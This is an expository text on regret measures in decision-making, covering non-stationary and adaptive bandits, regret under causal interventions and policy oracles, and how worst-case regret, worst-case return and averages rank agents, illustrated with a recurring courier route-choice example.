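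Within a single environment, the choice of comparator can't change the ranking, because it shifts every agent's regret by the same amount, here 300. But the shift differs between environments, so the ranking by worst case can change. Suppose the arms might also keep their payoffs for the whole game. A stubborn agent always plays the arm that starts at 0.8. A watchful agent starts on the same arm, tries the other one every twentieth round and moves if it pays more. If nothing changes, the watchful agent loses 0.6 on each of 50 trials, or 30 in total. If the arms swap, its dynamic regret is about 41 and its regret against the best fixed arm is about −259. The stubborn agent therefore has the lower worst-case regret against the best fixed arm, 0 compared with 30, but a much higher worst-case dynamic regret, 300 compared with about 41.

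### Limits on how much can change

No policy can keep dynamic regret low if the payoffs may change without restriction. Suppose that before each round a fair coin toss determines which of two arms pays 1 and which pays 0. Any agent earns half a point per round on average, while the moving comparator earns a full point. Over n rounds, dynamic regret therefore averages n/2 across all possible sequences of tosses, so it is at least n/2 on some sequence. The best fixed arm does little better than the agent, averaging about 513 points over 1,000 rounds to the agent's 500. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) states more generally that bounds on dynamic regret in online learning require some regularity in the comparator.

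One option is to limit the number of changes, L. They divide the game into L + 1 phases with fixed payoffs. An agent that knew when each phase began could start afresh each time and have regret of about √(Kn/(L + 1)) per phase, which adds up to √((L + 1)Kn). Auer and colleagues come close to this with Exp3.S, which differs from Exp3 in one step: after each round, every arm also receives a small share of the total weight. An arm that has paid badly for a long time therefore never falls so far behind that it can't recover. If the designer knows that the comparator switches arms at most S − 1 times, the regret is at most about

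2.62 √(Kn(S ln(Kn) + e)).

For the example with one swap, the guarantee is about 496 over 1,000 rounds, which is worse than the 300 lost by never switching. Over a million rounds with a swap halfway, the guarantee is about 20,900, while an agent that never switched would lose 300,000.

Counting changes works poorly when payoffs drift a little in every round. Besbes and colleagues instead limit the total variation V, which adds up the largest change in any arm's mean from each round to the next. The swap above has a total variation of 0.6, and a slow drift between the same payoffs would have the same total. Over all environments with variation of at most V, they prove that the minimax dynamic regret grows like

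(KV)^(1/3) n^(2/3),

apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of K.

For fixed K, the powers come from a strategy in which the opponent divides the game into batches of D rounds. In each batch, a randomly chosen arm is better than the rest by about 1/√D, which is too little for the agent to detect reliably before the batch ends. The agent then loses about √D per batch, or n/√D in all. Each batch uses about 1/√D of the variation budget, so the n/D batches use n/D^(3/2). Setting this total equal to V gives D = (n/V)^(2/3) and a regret of V^(1/3) n^(2/3). If V grows in proportion to n, so does the regret.

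Besbes and colleagues reach this rate with Rexp3, which restarts Exp3 from scratch every (K ln K)^(1/3) (n/V)^(2/3) rounds. They simulated Rexp3 on two arms whose reward probabilities rose and fell in waves, with 20,000 runs per setting. With V fixed at 3, regret grew like n^0.70, close to the predicted n^0.67. When they let V grow like √n, regret grew like n^0.92, noticeably faster than the predicted n^0.83.

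Part of this regret remains even when rewards are noiseless. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, proves that in this case, if V is at least 1, minimax dynamic regret still grows like √(KVn), up to a limit of n. One pull is enough to learn an arm's current reward, but the agent has to keep returning to the other arms in case one has improved.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

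Both L and V can exaggerate the difficulty. Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade (2025) observe in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* that if every arm's payoff rises and falls by the same amount, both may be large even though the best arm never changes. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, count only S, the number of times the best arm changes. Their method achieves regret of about √((S + 1)Kn), up to logarithmic factors, without knowing S in advance.

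Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, independently reach the same rate and also prove a stronger bound that counts only significant shifts. They call an arm unsafe once it has lost at least √(Kh) over some stretch of about h rounds, which is roughly the regret an agent would have anyway from learning during that stretch. A significant shift occurs when no safe arm is left. If a new arm becomes best by a margin of 0.1 but loses its lead within about 100 rounds, there is no significant shift, because the old arm has lost too little to become unsafe. Their algorithm retests discarded arms at random times and starts over when every arm has proved unsafe. Up to logarithms, its regret grows like the square root of the product of K, n and the number of significant phases, and it also matches the rate for total variation. It does not require the number of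 shifts or V as input. Suk (2024), in *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that the same algorithm also attains the best rates when the gaps between arms change smoothly. These rates lie between √n and n^(2/3), depending on how smooth the changes are.

### The cost of watching for a change

An agent that does very well when nothing changes can't also react quickly when something does. Suppose two arms pay exactly 0.5 and 0. In n rounds, UCB pulls the worse arm only about log n times, so it must go a stretch of the order of n/log n rounds without pulling it. If that arm's payoff rises to 1 at the start of the stretch, the agent loses 0.5 in every round until it pulls the arm again. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that any policy whose regret is logarithmic when nothing changes must have regret of at least the order of n/log n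 on some bandit that does change. Lecture notes from the University of Washington explain that a policy that allows for an abrupt change has to keep exploring the inferior arms to check whether one has happened.

Zhang works out the exact tradeoff for a simple case. Rewards are noiseless, the agent knows the size g of the gap, and at most one inferior arm improves, at an unknown time. If the agent may have regret of at most r when nothing changes, then the lowest worst-case regret it can achieve after a change is, up to constant factors,

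min { gn, g√((K − 1)n) + g²(K − 1)n / (r + g(K − 1)) }.

Suppose an agent faces two arms with a gap of 0.5 over 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constants, if it accepts a regret of 5 for monitoring, it risks losing about 500 after a change. Accepting 50 reduces that possible loss to about 100.

### Belief inertia

An agent that keeps exploring can still have high regret if it gives new evidence too little weight. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) prove that a single change can cause linear dynamic regret in three standard algorithms, however the designer tunes them. By "belief inertia" they mean that an average over many old rewards moves slowly when new ones arrive. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the opponent knows the algorithm and its settings when choosing the payoffs and the time of the change.

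Explore-then-commit is the easiest agent to mislead. For example, one arm could have a payoff of 1 during exploration while the others have 0. As soon as the agent commits to that arm, the arm's payoff could drop to 0 and another arm's could rise to 1. Because the agent never explores again, its regret would be at least (1 − 1/K)n.

The ε-greedy algorithm pulls a random arm with probability ε and otherwise the arm with the highest average so far. Suppose that in a game of n rounds, one arm always gives a payoff of 0.5, and a second arm gives 0 for the first half of the game and 1 afterwards. The second arm's average reaches 0.5 only when the agent has pulled it as often since the change as before it. At a constant rate of exploration, that takes about n/2 rounds, by which time the game is over. When ε is tiny, regret is high if the best arm changes early, because the agent takes so long to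 try the new best arm. For any ε, regret is at least n/8 in one of these cases.

UCB is harder to fool because it gives a bonus to arms it has seldom pulled. The opponent first makes all arms pay nothing, so the agent pulls them equally often and all the bonuses shrink together. Then one arm starts paying 1 and the others start paying a small amount. If the agent happens to pull one of the others first, that arm's average rises faster than its bonus falls, and the agent keeps pulling it. Suppose there are two arms, 10,000 rounds and a bonus of √(2 ln n / pulls). Both arms pay 0 for 1,200 rounds, and afterwards one pays 1 and the other 0.18. With probability one-half, the agent pulls the 0.18 arm next and never tries the better one again, so its expected regret is about 3,600. Mendelson and Tadmor's general lower bound is weaker, with worst-case regret above 0.07(1 − 1/K)n whenever n exceeds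 4K ln n.

### What restarts can achieve

Mendelson and Tadmor also say that worst-case regret stays linear when these algorithms restart periodically. Rexp3 has a rate of n^(2/3) even though it relies only on periodic restarts. The two results are consistent because the regret depends on how the number of restarts grows with n.

Suppose an algorithm can lose a × n to a single change without restarts. If it now starts afresh in each of d equal periods, and there are c changes, with c no greater than d, they prove a worst-case regret of at least

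(c/d) an + (1/20)(1 − c/d) √(Kdn).

A change can cause high regret in the period when it occurs, but the agent starts the next period without the misleading averages. The second term accounts for the regret from relearning the arms in every period. For explore-then-commit with two arms, a million rounds and one change, the bound is as follows.

| Periods d | Term for the change | Term for relearning | Lower bound on worst-case regret |
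|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 201 | 50,201 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 700 | 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,234 | 2,734 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 7,070 | 7,120 |

With a fixed number of periods, the loss from one change is a fixed share of n, so regret grows linearly with n. That share shrinks if the designer uses more periods in longer games, as Rexp3 does. For two arms, a variation of 0.6 and a million rounds, Rexp3 uses about 64 periods of some 15,700 rounds each. In a game a thousand times longer, each period is only a hundred times longer, so the share of the game that one change can spoil is a tenth as large.

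Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, adapt UCB to changing payoffs in three ways: resetting it periodically, using only the most recent rewards, and gradually discounting older ones. All three versions reach the minimax growth rate under a limit on total variation. The linear regret of ordinary UCB therefore comes from its unlimited memory, not from adding a bonus for uncertainty.

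### Policy regret

The payoffs considered so far can change, but not in response to the agent's actions. Often, though, payoffs do depend on what the agent has done. If a shop keeps offering discounts, its customers learn to wait for the next one, so it no longer makes sense to compare the shop's results with what it would have earned from "the same customers at full price".

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to the usual definition of regret. This definition adds up the payoffs the comparator's arm would have yielded in each round after the agent's actual earlier pulls. No policy could earn that total, since an agent that had pulled the comparator's arm all along would have met different payoffs. An algorithm can even lower its regret by reducing every arm's payoff. If some action causes every arm to yield nothing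 in the next round, an agent that repeats it will have low regret because both it and the comparator will earn almost nothing.

Policy regret compares the agent with what would really have happened. Let r(t; a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t after the pulls a₁ to aₜ. Arora and colleagues work with losses; in terms of rewards, their definition is

policy regret = maxᵧ Σₜ r(t; y, …, y) − E[ Σₜ r(t; I₁, …, Iₜ) ],

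where y is an arm that the comparator pulls in every round. If the environment ignores earlier pulls, this equals the ordinary regret against the best fixed arm.

Ordinary regret can be zero while policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n. Suppose two arms both pay 1 in the first round. If the agent pulls the left arm first, both arms pay 0 from then on. Otherwise, both keep paying 1. The arms always pay the same as each other, so ordinary regret is zero whatever the agent does. But over 1,000 rounds, an agent that chooses its first arm by coin toss earns on average about 500 fewer points than one that starts on the right. No algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than n, because the opponent can punish any first pull the agent is likely to make.

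A guarantee is possible if the environment responds only to the last m pulls. A fee for switching arms is an example with m = 1, because it depends only on the previous pull. Arora and colleagues make the agent hold each arm for a batch of τ rounds and then give the learning algorithm the batch's average reward. After the first m rounds of a batch, the environment responds as it would to an agent that had always pulled that arm. Longer batches make the averages more accurate but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. With Exp3 as the learning algorithm and τ of the order of n^(1/3), policy regret grows like n^(2/3). With Exp3.S instead, policy regret against comparators that switch arms a fixed number of times also grows like n^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

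## Regret under an intervention

After an intervention, an agent's return depends on how well it acts and on how good the new conditions are. We can separate the two by comparing the agent with the best policy for the same conditions. Let return(π, σ) be the return of policy π in the changed environment M(σ). The regret of π under the intervention σ is

regret(π, σ) = max over π′ of return(π′, σ) − return(π, σ),

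where π′ ranges over all the policies that the comparison allows. The policy that reaches the maximum is the ideal policy for σ, and it can differ from one intervention to the next. The worst-case regret of π over an intervention set Σ is

worst-case regret(π, Σ) = sup { regret(π, σ) : σ in Σ }.

Σ usually includes the trivial intervention that changes nothing, so that the original environment counts too.

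For the courier, Σ contains the normal day, the roadworks and the fuel shortage. The best possible returns on these days are 10, 8 and 2 deliveries per hour. An agent's regret on each day is the best possible return minus the agent's own return.

| Agent | Normal day | Roadworks | Fuel shortage | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always the Bridge) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B (always the Tunnel) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
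| C (Bridge on normal days, Tunnel otherwise) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Agent A's return falls by 8 in both the roadworks and the shortage, and regret shows why the two cases differ. Any drop in return is the sum of two parts:

drop in return = drop in the best possible return + rise in regret.

In the roadworks, the best possible return falls by 2 and A's regret rises by 6, so most of the loss comes from A's choice of route. In the shortage, the best possible return falls by 8, which accounts for the whole loss. Agent B seemed unaffected by the roadworks because the best possible return and B's regret both fell by 2, leaving its return unchanged. B's regret fell because the route it always takes had become the right one.

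*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) applies the same measure to predictive models, with expected error in place of return. In one of its examples, a model has to guess a number and can answer only 0.3 or 0.6. If the number is always 0.1, the answer 0.3 has a squared error of 0.04. If the number is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected squared error of 0.3 rises to 0.29. No guess could get below 0.25 in that case, and the answer 0.6 has an error of 0.26, so the regret of answering 0.3 rises only from 0 to 0.03.

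### What changes from the bandit definition

As in the bandit problem, the comparator acts in the same environment as the agent. For each intervention, we subtract the agent's performance from the comparator's, and the worst case is the largest difference. The opponent still reads the agent's policy, but now chooses the intervention, rather than the bandit, that maximizes the agent's regret.

The main difference is that bandit regret accumulates while the agent finds out which arm is best, whereas regret under an intervention is the shortfall of one policy in one environment. Suppose that during the roadworks a courier tries the Bridge for an hour and then takes the Tunnel for the other seven hours of the shift. The courier's cumulative regret is 6 deliveries, all from the first hour, but its final policy has zero regret. Agent A stays on the Bridge and has a regret of 6 deliveries every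 hour.

The closest bandit measure is simple regret, which counts only the agent's final choice. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) shows how it can conflict with cumulative regret. If an agent's cumulative regret over n rounds grows only like log n, its simple regret can shrink no faster than some power of n, while the simple regret of an agent that tries all arms equally often can shrink exponentially.

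The connection is exact for a bandit that Richens and Everitt describe as a causal model. Two hidden variables, X and Y, affect the payoffs, and the mean reward of arm d is

Σ P(x, y) U(d, x, y),

where the sum runs over the values of X and Y. An intervention on X or Y changes the means of the arms, and the agent's regret under the intervention is the gap of the arm it chooses.

Research on "causal bandits" also combines interventions with simple regret, but there the agent carries out the interventions. *Learning Good Interventions in Causal Graphs via Covering* (Sawarni, Madhavan and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that has to find the intervention with the highest expected reward in a given set. Such an agent is like a city engineer deciding which lanes to close, whereas the courier can only choose a route.

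### Influence diagrams and policy oracles

Richens and Everitt state their version of the definition using a causal influence diagram, a causal model with a decision variable D, a utility variable U and a set of chance variables that make up the environment. The agent may know nothing about the environment apart from the variables it observes.

Their main results use a particular intervention set, which consists of all mixtures of local interventions on the chance variables. They avoid soft interventions in general because some make sense only for certain graphs. If a disease causes a symptom, for instance, no intervention can make the disease depend on the symptom without creating a causal loop. A local intervention do(V = f(v)) adds no new causes, so this can't happen. It moves the probability of each value v′ to the value f(v′):

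P(v | pa; σ) = Σ P(v′ | pa), summed over all v′ with f(v′) = v.

Suppose the bridge has four open lanes on nine days in ten and three on the other days. An intervention that closes one lane leaves three open on nine days in ten and two on the others.

Under a mixture σ*, the probability of any outcome is the weighted average

P(v; σ*) = Σ pᵢ P(v; σᵢ).

The set of interventions is very large because it includes mixtures. Mixing interventions that fix every chance variable at chosen values can produce any probability distribution over the environment, given the right proportions. Richens and Everitt also include interventions that hide some of the agent's observations.

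They represent the agent as a policy oracle, a map that takes an intervention σ and returns a policy π_σ. The oracle is δ-optimal if, for every σ in Σ,

return(π_σ, σ) ≥ max over π′ of return(π′, σ) − δ.

In other words, its worst-case regret is at most δ. The definition doesn't specify how the agent arrives at its policy. It might use only what it learned before the change, or it might also use data from the new environment. Agent A also fits the definition, as an oracle that returns the same policy for every σ.

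Adding mixtures to Σ can't raise the worst-case regret of an agent like A. The agent's return in a mixture is the weighted average of its returns under the separate interventions, and no policy's return can exceed the weighted average of the separate best returns. The agent's regret is therefore at most the weighted average of its separate regrets. If the roadworks and the shortage are equally likely, the Bridge brings an average of 2 deliveries an hour and the Tunnel 4.5. A's regret is then 2.5, while the average of its regrets on the two days is 3.

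An oracle that changes its policy with σ has no such protection. It might take the Tunnel when told of roadworks and the Bridge when told of a shortage, with no regret in either case, but still take the Bridge when told that the two are equally likely. Its regret would then be 2.5. So mixtures also test whether an agent can weigh one possibility against another.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk, using their signs and medical history. The doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that can cure diseases and cause side effects. If the treatment cures a disease in 70% of cases, for example, the intervention is a mixture that removes the disease with probability 0.7 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.3. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't see whom it has cured, and can't learn the new risks by making random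 decisions and watching the results. The doctor's regret is how much worse they do than the best way of sorting patients on that ward. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret over a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

Their proof assumes that decisions don't affect the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect it, such as a robot that moves things around in a factory. The definition of regret is the same in both cases.

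### What the ideal policy may know

Richens and Everitt define the ideal policy as one that is perfectly suited to the changed environment but limited to the same observations as the agent. An example from their slides shows why this matters. A medical assistant learned to diagnose users who took painkillers when they felt ill. It then meets users who take them all the time because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches.

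Suppose one user in five is ill, and the assistant sees only whether someone takes painkillers. It earns 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise. At first only the ill take painkillers, and the rule "painkillers mean illness" is always right. After the change everyone takes them, so the assistant calls everyone ill and is right 20% of the time. The best rule that uses the same observation calls everyone healthy and is right 80% of the time, so the assistant's regret is 0.6. Its regret against a rule that could see the disease would be 0.8, but the additional 0.2 would be due to missing evidence, which no rule limited to the same observation could make up for.

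An agent may also lack information about the intervention itself. Suppose that nobody tells the courier what kind of day it is, and that it has to choose a route before setting out. If it takes the Bridge with probability p, its regret is

- 2(1 − p) on a normal day
- 6p during the roadworks
- 1 − p during the shortage.

Raising p lowers the regret on the normal day and raises it during the roadworks. The worst-case regret is the larger of the two, and it is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/4. It is then 1.5, and no uninformed courier can do better.

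With more information, the lowest possible worst-case regret falls.

| What the courier knows each morning | Policy with the lowest worst-case regret | Its worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bridge with probability 1/4 | 1.5 |
| Whether something is wrong | Bridge on normal days, otherwise Bridge with probability 1/7 | 0.86 |
| Exactly what has changed | Tunnel during roadworks, otherwise Bridge | 0 |

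Part of an agent's regret is therefore due to missing information. Agent C has a worst-case regret of 1, and the lowest it could have achieved with what it knows is 0.86. Agent A has a worst-case regret of 6, mostly because of its own choices, since even a courier that knows nothing can achieve 1.5.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) contains a smaller example of the same kind. An agent learns by watching a demonstrator who always chooses the same action and receives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in another, but the demonstrations look identical in both. An agent that chooses the second action with probability p has a regret of (1 − p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 1/4. An agent that copies the demonstrator has a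 worst-case regret of 1/2. A single trial of the second action would reveal the environment, after which the agent could act without regret.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this kind of regret "irreducible". In their example, two T-shaped mazes look the same to the agent but need opposite turns. Reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns −1. An agent that picks a turn by coin toss earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both mazes, and no policy has lower worst-case regret.

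Allowing only comparators with the same observations as the agent would not change the courier's irreducible regret, because we would still choose the comparator separately for each intervention. "Always take the Tunnel" needs no information and earns 8 during the roadworks. This policy attains the maximum in the definition for the roadworks, and "always take the Bridge" attains it for the other two days.

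To remove that advantage, we have to compare the agent with one policy that serves for every intervention. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this for averages over a probability distribution of environments. They show that

average regret = (average return of the best single policy − agent's average return) + irreducible regret,

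where the irreducible regret is the lowest average regret that any single allowed policy can reach. If the courier's three days are equally likely, always taking the Tunnel averages 5.67 deliveries an hour, always taking the Bridge averages 4.67, and a fully informed courier averages 6.67. Agent A's average regret of 2 then consists of 1 for taking the wrong route and 1 for not knowing the day. Agent B's average regret of 1 is all irreducible.

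The better comparator depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between couriers cares about deliveries, so a courier with a radio deserves credit for the radio, and the informed ideal policy is the fairer standard. Someone trying to improve a courier needs to split the regret into its two parts to see whether to work on the courier's judgement or buy it a radio.

### Agents that nobody tells about the change

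A policy oracle receives σ as an input, through a channel that the causal model does not include. Real agents seldom receive this input, so they have to infer from their observations that something has changed.

Richens and Everitt answer that known changes are the easier case. An agent that can keep its regret below δ without a description of the change can also do so with one, because it can ignore the description. The same is true of an agent that guesses σ and acts on its guess. So an agent needs all the knowledge required for handling known changes to handle unknown ones too.

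This reply is enough for their purpose of establishing what an agent must know, but it doesn't help predict how an agent will do when nobody tells it about the change. A courier can have zero regret when it is told each morning what has changed, but without that information its worst-case regret is at least 1.5. A test that supplies σ shows whether the agent can work out the consequences of a change, but not whether it would notice one.

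Sometimes an agent learns of the intervention. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which also defines an agent as a policy oracle, describes a program that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The program learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If the program is "robustly capable", the paper's term for having zero regret under every intervention, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and answers questions about wind from how often the wind usually blows, or from the other instruments' readings.

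An agent without such a message can use probabilities. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026), the agent assigns a probability to every combination of current state and intervention, and updates these probabilities after each observation. It has to consider the two together because one observation can be evidence about both. When a delivery rover's wheels slip, for example, the cause may be one icy corner or a change in road conditions across the whole city. The agent then seeks the highest expected return given these probabilities, rather than the lowest worst-case regret.

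Such an agent may never find out which intervention took place. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that someone has altered so that it lands heads three times in four. The alteration might turn half of all tails into heads, or it might turn all tails into heads and half of all heads into tails. The agent can't tell which by tossing the coin. This doesn't affect its regret, because regret depends only on the resulting environment.

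*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also gives its agents no message about the change. They see only their own history, so anything they know about the change has to be in their memory. They have to spend time finding out what has happened, so their regret again includes the reward they lose while learning, as it does in a bandit problem.

### How the score depends on the intervention set

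As with a class of bandits, enlarging Σ can raise an agent's worst-case regret but never lower it. In the courier example, the last row of the table adds a flood that closes the tunnel but doesn't affect the bridge. The Bridge then brings 10 deliveries an hour and the Tunnel none. Agent C can tell that something is wrong, so it takes the Tunnel and makes no deliveries.

| Intervention set | A | B | C |
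|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day only | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Normal day and fuel shortage | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Normal day, fuel shortage and roadworks | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| All of these and the flood | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Adding the roadworks to the set moves Agent A from best to worst, and adding the flood moves it back to best, although none of the agents has changed its behaviour. Adding the flood also changes the best policy for an uninformed courier, which should now take the Bridge with probability 5/8 instead of 1/4. The lowest worst-case regret such a courier can reach rises from 1.5 to 3.75.

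Worst-case regrets over different sets of interventions are therefore not comparable. If one courier has a worst-case regret of 2 in a city with few disruptions and another has 6 in a city with many, the second may still be better in both cities. The only safe inference is that a regret bound over a set also holds over every subset, so a small δ over all mixtures of local interventions, as in Richens and Everitt's theorems, is a much stronger guarantee than the same δ over a handful of test conditions.

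A bound also covers every mixture of the environments in the set, as long as the agent can see which one it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for a set of mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese. If a policy's regret is at most ε in every maze, its average return is within ε of the best possible no matter how often each maze comes up, and the converse holds. Their guarantee doesn't extend to mazes outside the set, so whoever chooses Σ has to decide which changes the agent should be ready for. A single unlikely intervention in Σ can determine the worst-case regret as easily as a likely one.

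## Ranking agents by worst-case regret, worst-case return and averages

To rank the three couriers, we have to reduce each one's results on the three days to a single number. This can be the worst or average return, or the worst or average regret. The averages below treat the three days as equally likely.

| Agent | Worst-case regret | Worst-case return | Average regret | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
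| A (always the Bridge) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4.67 |
| B (always the Tunnel) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5.67 |
| C (Bridge on normal days, Tunnel otherwise) | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 6.33 |

Worst-case regret ranks C first, B second and A last. Worst-case return ranks A first and ties B and C. The two averages necessarily give the same ranking.

### A guaranteed minimum or an avoidable loss

The fuel shortage decides the ranking by worst-case return. No courier can make more than 2 deliveries an hour that day, so no agent's worst-case return can exceed 2. Agent A makes 2, while B and C make 1. Results on other days count only if they fall below an agent's result in the shortage. A's return of 2 during the roadworks therefore doesn't lower its score, although the Tunnel would have returned 8. B and C tie even though C does better on normal days and equally well on the others.

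Worst-case return is the right measure when falling below some minimum would be a disaster. A hospital that needs two deliveries an hour whatever happens should hire A, because only A can guarantee them. Worst-case regret is the right measure when we want to know how much an agent could lose by not making better choices. By that measure A is the riskiest courier, since it can lose 6 deliveries an hour.

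The two measures also lead to different policies. If nobody tells the courier what kind of day it is, always taking the Bridge gives the highest worst-case return, 2 deliveries an hour. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret takes the Bridge with probability 1/4. With that policy, the courier makes only 1.25 deliveries an hour in the shortage but 6.5 during the roadworks, compared with 2 during the roadworks if the courier always takes the Bridge.

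Worst-case regret and worst-case return can rank agents differently only because the ideal return varies between environments. If it were the same in every environment, worst-case regret would equal the ideal return minus the worst-case return, and the two rankings would be identical. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) set out more general conditions under which measures of robustness agree or disagree, and test them on case studies from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands.

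Choosing by worst-case return can lead to much higher worst-case regret than necessary, and choosing by worst-case regret can greatly reduce the guaranteed return. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, study a seller who has to set a price knowing only the average and the upper limit of what buyers would pay. In the least favourable case they examined, the pricing rule with the highest worst-case revenue had about 1.7 times the lowest possible worst-case regret. The rule with the lowest worst-case regret guaranteed as little as 45% of the highest revenue that the seller could have guaranteed.

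An agent with low worst-case regret can still do badly in the worst environment. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) points out that a decision chosen to minimise regret may protect less against the worst scenario than one based only on a forecast, because it may give up performance in bad scenarios to gain more in good ones. For example, suppose the ideal return is 100 in a good environment and 10 in a bad one. One agent earns 80 in the good environment and 9 in the bad one, and another earns 95 and 1. Their worst-case regrets are 20 and 9, so the second agent ranks higher, although it earns much less than the first in the bad environment.

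### Environments in which nobody can do well

Worst-case return is least informative when the set contains an environment in which every agent fails. Suppose a snowstorm closes both routes. Every courier then has a worst-case return of 0, so the measure can't distinguish between them. Their regret in the storm is also 0, so the storm doesn't change their worst-case regrets. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) prefers regret to utility partly for this reason.

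Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw the problem in experiments where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. They trained agents against a program that kept selecting mazes on which the agent's return was low. With most of the training distributions they tried, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the selected mazes, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in its usual corner. The trained agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from. A program that selects for high regret would not favor unsolvable mazes, because regret is zero when no agent can reach the cheese.

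Noise has a similar effect in prediction, as the guessing example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. The number to guess is always 0.1 in one case and randomly 0 or 1 in the other. The two allowed answers compare as follows.

| Answer | Error, always 0.1 | Error, 0 or 1 | Worst-case error | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

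The answer 0.6 has the lower worst-case error, although it is only slightly better on the noisy numbers and much worse on the predictable ones. Regret excludes unavoidable error, so 0.3 has the lower worst-case regret. Agarwal and Zhang conclude that worst-case error is a reasonable target if all the distributions are about equally noisy, but not if their noise levels differ widely.

They also give an example where using regret arguably leads to the worse choice. Three models have these errors on two distributions, where 0.51 stands for a number just above one-half.

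| Model | Error on the first | Error on the second | Worst-case error | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Worst-case regret selects model 2 over model 3 because model 2 scores 0.01 higher on the first distribution, even though it scores 0.5 lower on the second. This happens because model 1 is perfect on the first distribution, though useless on the second. Its perfect score gives the other two models a high regret that they could avoid only by becoming like model 1.

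### Why the two averages always agree

Let w(σ) be the probability of intervention σ, and best(σ) the ideal return under it. Then

average regret(π) = Σ w(σ) [best(σ) − return(π, σ)]

= Σ w(σ) best(σ) − average return(π).

The first term in the second line doesn't depend on π, so it is the same for every agent. In the courier example this term is 6.67, and subtracting the average returns of 4.67, 5.67 and 6.33 from it gives the average regrets in the first table. An agent with a higher average return always has a lower average regret, as long as the probabilities and comparators are the same for every agent.

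Subtracting the ideal return can therefore change a ranking only if we rescale the regrets first or combine them in some way other than a plain weighted average, such as taking the maximum. A recent study of climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), calculates the regret of each candidate policy in many modelled states of the world. It selects one policy by the lowest maximum regret and, as an alternative, one by the lowest mean regret. Picking the policy with the highest mean welfare would have given the same alternative without calculating regrets.

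Calculating an average requires probabilities, and the ranking can depend heavily on them. Suppose 90% of days are normal, 9% bring a fuel shortage and 1% bring roadworks. A's average regret is then 0.06, C's is 0.09 and B's is 1.89, so A moves from last place to first. Each agent's worst-case regret stays the same because it doesn't depend on probabilities. That makes it useful when nobody knows how often each change will happen, but it also means that reliable information about frequencies doesn't affect the score.

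*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares several such measures on a model of when to replace bus engines. One decision rule treats estimated probabilities as exact, while the others allow for varying degrees of error. The rule that treats them as exact ranks last by worst-case performance but second by worst-case regret.

### Units and normalised regret

Adding a constant to every return in one environment leaves regret unchanged, because the ideal return changes by the same amount. Suppose the city pays couriers a bonus worth 5 deliveries an hour during the shortage, whichever route they take. Each agent's regret stays the same, but B and C now have a worst-case return of 6. A's is still 2 because of the roadworks, so A falls from first place to last when the agents are ranked by worst-case return.

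Multiplying the returns in every environment by the same factor would not affect the ranking, but multiplying them in only one environment can. If each delivery during the shortage counts for ten, perhaps because the parcels contain medicine, B and C have a regret of 10 that day, and A has the lowest worst-case regret, 6. Worst-case regret therefore requires a common unit across environments. Deliveries per hour may provide one, but points in different video games don't.

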